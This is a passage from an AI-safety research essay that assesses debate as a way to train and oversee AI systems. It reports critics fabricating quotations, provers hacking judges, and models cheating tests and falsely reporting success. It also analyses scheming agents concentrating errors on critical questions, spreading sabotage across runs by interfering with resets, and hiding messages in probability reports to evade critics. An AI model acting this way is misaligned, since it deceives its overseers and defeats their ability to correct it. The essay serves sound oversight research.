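KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 search steps.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a transformer. The table shows how often an adversary won after being trained against each finished defender.

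| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | 512 | 91% |
| The same, in a later version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Defending KataGo against a known attack was easy. After nine rounds of training, it reliably beat all the earlier adversaries if it could search a little. But a new adversary still won 81% of games against it, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human player would find no harder to handle than the original.

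The defences did make attacks harder. The same adversary won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps. However, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could train against. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself is the cause, because a player that only faces an identical opponent may explore too little and settle in a local equilibrium.

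This is a reason to doubt that a debate critic trained on a fixed set of planted lies will catch new ones, even if they are very similar to those it was trained on.

### How far the comparison with debate goes

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, so an opponent who finds one weakness can use it to win nearly every game. Debates start from different questions, so a critic's blind spot about one subject may affect only a small share of debates. High exploitability in Go therefore doesn't imply that a trained prover would lie on most questions.

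The adversaries also trained against a fixed opponent, whereas a critic in training keeps learning. That learning helps only if the critic adapts faster than the prover finds its weaknesses, and the first Go adversary needed very little training to exploit its opponent.

A weakness in the critic does no harm if the prover never discovers it. In self-play, for example, neither copy of KataGo discovered the ring attack, although the attack would have beaten the other copy. After debate training, the developer keeps only the prover's opening answer, so nobody can exploit the critic later. Training against an exploitable critic can therefore produce an honest prover, but with further training the prover may find a lie that the critic can't refute and stop being honest.

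Debate is also supposed to favour the honest side, which has no equivalent in Go. But a debate judge can be fooled, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner without error.

### Early experiments with debaters

In the 2018 paper that introduced debate, Irving and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a network trained to recognize digits from a handful of pixels. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose six pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The debaters chose their moves by search and had no learned policies, so the experiment tested the debate game but not the training of debaters.

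Later experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) gave the debaters the text and hid it from the judge. To make a debater stronger without training it, the team sampled several arguments and kept the one a judge model rated most convincing. As debaters got stronger, they improved more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones, and judges became more accurate.

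Much of that benefit may have come from the debaters' access to the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. They also describe 2024 experiments by Kenton and others in which weak models judged strong ones on mathematics, code and logic. Debate did only slightly better in those experiments than consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

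In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned a language model on QuALITY to prefer the kinds of speeches that won, with the text again hidden from the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points as the debaters improved, while training consultants brought no such gain. They measured the debaters' skill by win rate against other checkpoints (saved versions of the model), a method that would also have missed KataGo's weakness.

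Such comparisons depend heavily on the judge's quality. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained that earlier work had found that stronger consultants made the judge less accurate, but that its judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The 2024 experiment therefore used a judge trained to give calibrated probabilities. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* likewise combined self-play with a judge trained on questions with known answers.

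### Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most informative training experiment so far. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the same weights for the prover and the critic. The prover wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and a smaller frozen model judged whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times. The prover's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The team used the correct answers only to measure results.

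One study compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. The first rewarded the prover based on the same judge's verdict, and the second rewarded it for matching the known answer.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Roughly stable |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Roughly stable |

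Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, the prover learned to write comments that imitated the judge or the absent critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports less conspicuous exploits, in which models trained on grade-school mathematics exploited untrained judges with ordinary wrong solutions.

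Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. It is closely related to the reward gap. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a wrong answer earns the prover 0.6 points less on average than a right one. The coefficient is the geometric mean of this difference and the difference between the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of rejected answers that are right. It fell steadily under the judge alone but held up much longer under debate. Under debate, wrong answers therefore probably kept losing a similar amount of reward against the current critics.

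This result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a companion post with the same title that the prover's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins no matter what the prover writes, the reward gap shrinks almost to zero. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, though they may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

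Even with the limits, the critic did not become honest. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this instruction, and by the end the critic rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the prover's solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a determined defence attorney and accept some dishonesty from it because only the prover's first answer is kept.

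Wells and others found a worse version of this in concurrent work, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. The prover's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the Wells team's model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began, which left less to learn from honest criticism.

To check whether training had settled, the DeepMind team also matched provers and critics saved up to 5% of the training run apart. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of the run and the prover after about 40%, and the team saw no clear cycling. They had cut the learning rate to a quarter of the single-player value to keep training stable. These results are some evidence against the cycles that theory allows, but neighbouring checkpoints are likely to share weaknesses, and none was trained to beat a frozen opponent.

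### Does the critic need training?

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) found that an untrained critic may be enough. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and had a weaker model score the outcomes. The group could then strengthen either side by selecting its best-scoring replies. The questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

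Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge preferred sometimes made the prover less accurate. Adding a critic generally corrected this. But using the best of ten critiques instead of a random one did not improve the prover's accuracy by more than the margin of error.

DeepMind's preliminary runs with a frozen critic suggest the opposite, since they did no better than training on the judge alone. The two results may be compatible. Unlike selecting from a fixed pool, thousands of training steps can produce a lie that the model would almost never have written originally. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimizing the critic may help only once the prover has learned to exploit the untrained one. The group's main analysis also used only 28 questions, too few to detect small gains.

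This method comes close to measuring slack. In the sampled game, the critic's exact best response to a solution is the critique that gives the prover the lowest score. The prover's average score against random critiques minus its average against these best responses would be a lower bound on the untrained critic's slack. Arcadia Alignment focused on accuracy instead.

Critics are already being trained in other ways. Li and colleagues cite Shao and others (2025), who trained models at large scale on mathematical proofs, with one model criticizing a proof and another criticizing the criticism. For prover-estimator debate, the only training result discussed so far comes from Guan and Hou, who used small models and found that the prover never received a clearly positive reward.

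The next table asks the same questions of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Did more skill favour true answers? | Search for a best response | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | Not tested by training | Search within each game | Judge's accuracy |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes, with the text hidden | None | Judge's accuracy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes, by a few points | None | Judge's accuracy |
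| Arcadia Alignment | Critics helped, but stronger ones had no clear effect | Among sampled replies | Prover's accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, with a word limit | Nearby checkpoints only | Both accuracies |

None of these studies relied on win rates alone, so they provide real evidence that debate can favour the truth, but almost all of that evidence comes from questions with known answers and from AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that human judges may benefit more than the weak models used in their place.

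### When one side is stronger

Differences in role can give one debater an advantage even when both are copies of one model and so, in principle, equally skilled. The DeepMind critic, for example, gained an advantage from reading the solution before replying to it. The judge is usually weaker than both debaters.

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of untrained models on programming and visual puzzles, with the stronger model in each pair debating and the weaker one judging. In three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and debate made the judge more accurate than consultancy did. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate, while the share of right ones they rejected was about the same. If a win is worth 1 and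 a loss 0, this widens the reward gap between right and wrong solutions by 0.07 to 0.10.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate had no effect. These judges checked the solutions less often after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

A critic that knows whether a solution is correct may still struggle to convince a judge. The DeepMind team trained one critic with known answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately. Another critic, rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too noisy, for the critic to learn from them.

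Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study how success depends on the difference in ability. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and the system it oversees, and rate both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The weaker side's chance of winning at a gap of g points is

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)).

The weaker player's chance of winning is 36% at an Elo gap of 100 points, 24% at 200 and 9% at 400. A model's Elo rating in an oversight game rises with its general ability, but only between two plateaus. On the lower plateau the model can't play the game at all, and on the upper one extra ability no longer helps. The gap between two models in a game can therefore be much smaller than the gap in their general ability, which makes some games better suited to oversight than others.

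One proposal for overseeing a much stronger model is nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose the total gap is 400 Elo points and the game gives the overseer a 300-point head start. Direct oversight leaves the overseer 100 points behind, with a 36% chance of success. Two steps of 200 points each put the overseer 100 points ahead at each step, and the chance that both succeed is 0.64² = 41%. With four steps, each step is more likely to succeed, but the chance that all four do falls to 33%.

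Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a gap of 400 points in general ability, nested oversight succeeds about 52% of the time in their debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three games they tested. These rates fall as the overseen system gets stronger. Even the debate rate would be far too low to rely on. The models had not been trained to play the games, so the figures describe unequal players near the start of training more than players near equilibrium.

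### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments measured the slack of a trained pair of debaters. Kirchner and colleagues came closest in their work on prover-verifier games, where they trained new provers to deceive frozen verifiers. A similar test of the DeepMind debaters would have to attack both the prover and the critic.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a slack of 0.01 can be detected with about 20,000 debates per critic, which is enough to tell an improvement of that size from chance at two standard errors. Finding the better critic is harder. The adversary that exposed KataGo's ring weakness used 14% as much training compute as KataGo itself, so a brief search that finds no better critic would be weak evidence that the slack is small.

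The reward gap is also unknown, because a judge's accuracy during training shows how much a wrong answer loses against the current critic, not against a good one. With a reward gap of 0.6, a slack of 0.01 would limit wrong answers to about 3%, and a slack of 0.1 would limit them to 33%. Nobody knows which slack is closer to that of a trained debater.

The dishonest fraction is hard to isolate even where the correct answers are known. The DeepMind prover was wrong on about 25% of new problems at its peak, but many of these were probably beyond its ability. Training on known answers did 2.6 percentage points better, which roughly indicates how many errors better supervision could have prevented. Some of that difference may come from the judge's mistakes and some from imperfect play, but the experiment can't separate the two.

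Researchers have barely tested the depth and stability of arguments in debate. The DeepMind debates had at most three turns and didn't divide a claim into subclaims, so we can't use them to estimate ρ or how quickly slack must shrink as arguments get deeper. No one has measured how often a trained prover can find a stable argument.

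## Can the remaining errors fall on the questions that matter?

Suppose debate training leaves at most 0.1% of a system's answers wrong. That allows ten wrong answers in 10,000 questions. If ten of those questions are critical, meaning that a single wrong answer could do serious harm, the system could get all ten wrong and still meet the limit.

If the ten errors fell at random, the chance that at least one landed on a critical question would be about 1%, and the chance that all ten did would be about 1 in 3 × 10³³. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats failures as random. The worst case for safety is a capable model that can choose which questions to get wrong.

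### Giving critical questions more weight

Let w be the share of questions that are critical, and let the overall error rate be at most ε. Even if every error falls on a critical question, the error rate among critical questions is at most ε/w. In the example, ε and w are both 0.1%, so the bound is 100%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't rule this out, because it only limits the average error over the distribution of questions. With ε set to 1%, the theorem limits wrong answers to 5%. If critical questions make up 5% or less of the distribution, all of them could be answered wrongly within that limit.

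A developer can lower the bound by sampling critical questions more often in training. If they make up half of the training questions and the overall error rate is still at most 0.1%, the error rate among them is at most 0.2%. The error rate among ordinary questions is also at most 0.2%, so the extra protection sacrifices little accuracy on them. With only ten critical questions, each has 5% of the weight, so a prover that always gives the same answer to a question can't get any of them wrong without exceeding the 0.1% limit.

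Raising the payoffs on critical questions has a similar effect. If they make up 0.1% of questions, multiplying their payoffs by 999 gives them half the total weight. But they still appear only once in a thousand questions, so the prover trains on fewer of them and its updates are noisier.

Either method requires the developer to recognize critical questions before training. Suppose the developer finds nine of the ten and gives those nine half of the weight. The tenth stays among the ordinary questions with about 0.005% of the weight, so the prover can always get it wrong without exceeding the 0.1% limit. Some questions are critical only because of how people use the answer. For example, whether a program is safe matters much more when somebody is about to run it on a company's main servers. A model that can tell practice questions from real decisions could also answer only the practice questions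 correctly.

### When no single decision matters much

A developer doesn't need to find the critical questions if there aren't any. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must therefore be unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources quickly.

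Let S be the largest difference in value that any single decision can make, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. (Christiano writes ρ for this, but here ρ stands for stability.) Let k be the latency, the number of steps before the developer can train the system on what it has just done, and let T be the total number of steps. With a perfect training objective, Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

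O(S k √T).

This follows from taking a run in which an aligned system makes every decision and replacing its decisions with the actual ones, one step at a time. Each replacement loses some value, and these losses add up to the total. Each loss depends on a single decision, so training can reduce it. If the losses are convex functions of the weights, ordinary gradient descent keeps their sum within a multiple of √T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero the longer the system runs.

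Losses aren't convex in a neural network's weights, so Christiano can't prove the bound for real systems. He still expects something similar to hold, because any difficulty in finding good weights also limits the best aligned model that training could produce. This reasoning requires the aligned model to be about as easy to find as a misaligned one, which may not be true if debate training settles in a bad local equilibrium.

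Debate also doesn't provide a perfect objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore adds a second term for the fraction ε′ of mistakes that remain at equilibrium:

O(S k √T + S ε′ T).

The next table shows both terms for S = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, ignoring constants.

| Decisions | Loss while learning | Loss from remaining mistakes | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
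| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.011 |

After a million decisions, most of the loss comes from the remaining mistakes, and more training experience no longer helps much. The average loss approaches Sε′, which is 0.01 here. This is harmless if S is the loss from a failed experiment, but if S is the value of everything at stake, the first mistake can lose all of it.

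Good past performance doesn't reduce the number of future errors that a regret bound allows. The forum comment *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible* gives the example of a model whose total regret is 1,000 below the provable bound. The model could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly and still satisfy the bound.

A low-stakes situation can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the individual steps. The low-stakes assumption only gives developers time to correct the training, and they can't do that unless their objective detects the harm.

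### Treating every error as deliberate

The safety case sketch applies this reasoning to its AI research agent, which works in the offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time. In each run, the agent does work that would take people one to two weeks, and the developer then resets the datacentre. Debate evaluates every action, and the developer retrains the agent every k steps.

Since nobody has a good way to tell where the reward signal fails, the sketch assumes that every error has the worst possible outcome, as if the agent were trying to do harm as competently as possible. It then argues that sabotage would require at least Z bad actions, such as faking data or planting bugs, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run.

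Whether this works depends on how errors are spread across runs. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and Z is 30. A run then contains ten errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about 1 in 4 million. But an agent with the same average error rate could make no errors in two runs out of three and 30 in the third.

In general, if the agent takes n actions per run and the error rate is only an average over runs, the chance of sabotage in a given run can be as high as nε/Z. Keeping that chance below 1 in 1,000 in this example would require an error rate below 3 in a million. If the developer could show that the error rate stays below 0.1% within every run, the agent could never take more than ten bad actions in a run. Retraining during the run helps keep the rate that low only if debate catches the bad actions.

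The sketch lists other ways the argument could fail. Training during deployment may make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer actions. The agent could also spread sabotage over many runs by interfering with the resets, or by relying on other runs, which use the same underlying model and will tend to make the same choices.

### When one error is enough

In a high-stakes setting, where a single error can be a disaster, two of the sketch's four main claims fail. The system can do unacceptable harm even at a low error rate, and the developer can't keep that rate low by waiting for errors and then retraining. The sketch includes some ideas for such settings, but with little confidence.

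One idea is to train on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. The model proposes many actions, debate evaluates them, and the developer updates the model while its mistakes are still harmless. The developer can then compare the candidates to reduce the error rate further. As with repeated debates, this doesn't help if the model always makes the same mistake on a critical question. UK AISI's suggestion of averaging over many outputs rather than relying on one has the same weakness.

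Developers could also search for the "bad contexts" in which a model would misbehave and include them in training. They may need a method for this anyway, to check that the model isn't avoiding good strategies during training. The search would partly solve the problem of recognizing critical questions, because it would start from the model's behaviour rather than a list of dangerous topics. Researchers have suggested using interpretability tools and singular learning theory, but nobody has a reliable method yet.

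In its learning theory agenda, UK AISI asks whether models could abstain from questions where they are unsafe or unsure. Abstaining would reduce accidental errors, but it would also remove the hardest questions from training. It also would not prevent deliberate errors, because a model deliberately answering a critical question wrong would not abstain.

The agenda also includes finding regret bounds that hold in environments with "traps", or irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves such a bound for an agent that can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. The agent's regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting. This is encouraging for tasks that a person could do correctly if asked. But debate is meant for questions that people can't answer unaided, so the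 debate itself would have to act as the mentor, and its errors would again be a problem.

### Guarantees for each question

In Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, a false answer to any question, however rarely the question comes up, loses a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Training rewards only the average payoff, but the developer can also run the protocol after training to check a particular answer before someone acts on it. If that answer is false, it loses with at least this probability, whatever the prover has learned.

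With ρ = 4 and five levels, about 7,100 debates per answer would give at least a 99% chance of catching every false answer among the ten critical ones. Checking those ten would take 71,000 debates, compared with 71 million for all 10,000 questions. The developer still has to recognize which questions are critical, but only when using the answers, when it is much clearer what depends on them.

A guarantee that holds only on average can't support this kind of check. The theorem for prover-estimator debate allows the estimator to be badly wrong about a few questions, and any of these may be critical.

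The guarantee for each question still requires a valid rule for combining subclaims, and true answers need stable arguments to survive. Above all, people must judge the final claim correctly. If they consistently accept one kind of false claim, a prover may be able to base its whole argument on such claims and survive every debate. People are most likely to make such consistent errors on unfamiliar questions, and many critical questions will be unfamiliar.

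In the discussion under the UK AISI agenda, Irving outlined a way to weaken the assumption about human judgment. Under the weaker assumption, people answer some small, unknown fraction of questions wrongly. The protocol would check whether errors in the worst possible places could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. The sketch treats the agent's errors in the same way. The developer would be better protected but get fewer answers, and critical questions may often be among those left unanswered.

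### Do strategic errors require a motive?

A debater that plays imperfectly can make non-random errors without trying to do harm. Training removes lies faster when they lose the debater more reward. If critical questions are harder to judge, lies about them lose less reward and persist longer.

Suppose again that a prover lies on 10% of questions at the start of training and is penalized, with strength 0.05, for departing from its starting policy. If each lie reduces its reward by 0.2, training reduces lies to about 0.2% of questions. Now suppose that 0.1% of questions are critical and so hard to judge that a lie about them reduces the reward by only 0.002. The prover then still lies on about 9.6% of those questions, nearly 50 times the rate for ordinary ones, even though it has no goal except its reward. The overall rate is 0.21%, so the average hardly shows the difference.

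Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about using AI agents for alignment research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that even if the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), training for human approval concentrates their errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents with the same weights and training data also tend to make related mistakes, so a hundred papers supporting the same conclusion may share one flaw.

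The most important output of such research is an estimate of whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. It is also among the hardest to check, because researchers can't safely test the system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They rely instead on indirect tests and must judge how much these reveal. If the estimate is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, and retraining would then come too late.

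This weakens another hope in the safety case sketch, that people make fewer errors where errors are more severe. People tend to take more care when they know a lot is at stake, but extra care doesn't help much if they lack a reliable way to judge the answer, as is often the case for the most consequential questions in alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues support their case mostly with reasoning and examples from the history of science. They also cite developers' reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models with no known hidden plan can behave badly on hard tasks. They are weaker evidence that such errors escape notice, since the developers caught these.

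Imperfect play can therefore cause errors on critical questions when those questions are also hard to judge, but it doesn't explain why a prover would target a question because it is critical. A prover whose only aim is reward has no reason to prefer one of two lies that lose the same reward, even if one would ruin an experiment and the other would misstate a date. A prover with aims of its own could choose the more harmful lie, save its errors for the runs that matter, and coordinate several errors.

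Slack allows such a prover because lies on one question in a thousand hardly change the average payoff, so training does little to remove them. But the preference for harm would have to come from somewhere other than slack, such as earlier training. A developer who can't rule out that preference has good reason to plan for the worst case, as in the sketch, although that case probably overstates the danger from a system that is merely imperfect.

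### Hidden aims without wrong answers

A debater may be able to pursue its own aims without giving any wrong answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many true arguments can support the same correct verdict, and the debater chooses among them. In their example, a debater asked only whether a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that proves it is and also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

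In the version of doubly-efficient debate for noisy human judgment, the prover reports a probability at every step. A prover can encode a hidden message by shifting each report slightly up or down. If the shifts are small enough, the critic can't distinguish them from sampling noise, and the prover wins almost as often as it would without them. Over many steps, though, the shifts can convey substantial information to the judge. Letting the critic challenge the average of many recent reports catches smaller persistent shifts, but the judge has to do more checking.

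The result concerns information in the transcript. It doesn't show that trained debaters develop hidden aims or that this information would cause harm. But limits on error rates don't constrain the information, because it can be present even when every answer is correct. The safety case sketch acknowledges a similar problem with research papers that contain only true claims but are subtly misleading.

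One possible remedy is what UK AISI calls unexploitable search. When a request has many valid solutions, the developer would make the model choose among them at random, so that it couldn't select the one that best served another purpose. For example, there are usually many correct ways to write a program, and some make a later attack easier. UK AISI lists the formal definition of such a search and experiments on it as open problems. It suggests using tasks with a planted hidden objective to test training methods that reward variety.
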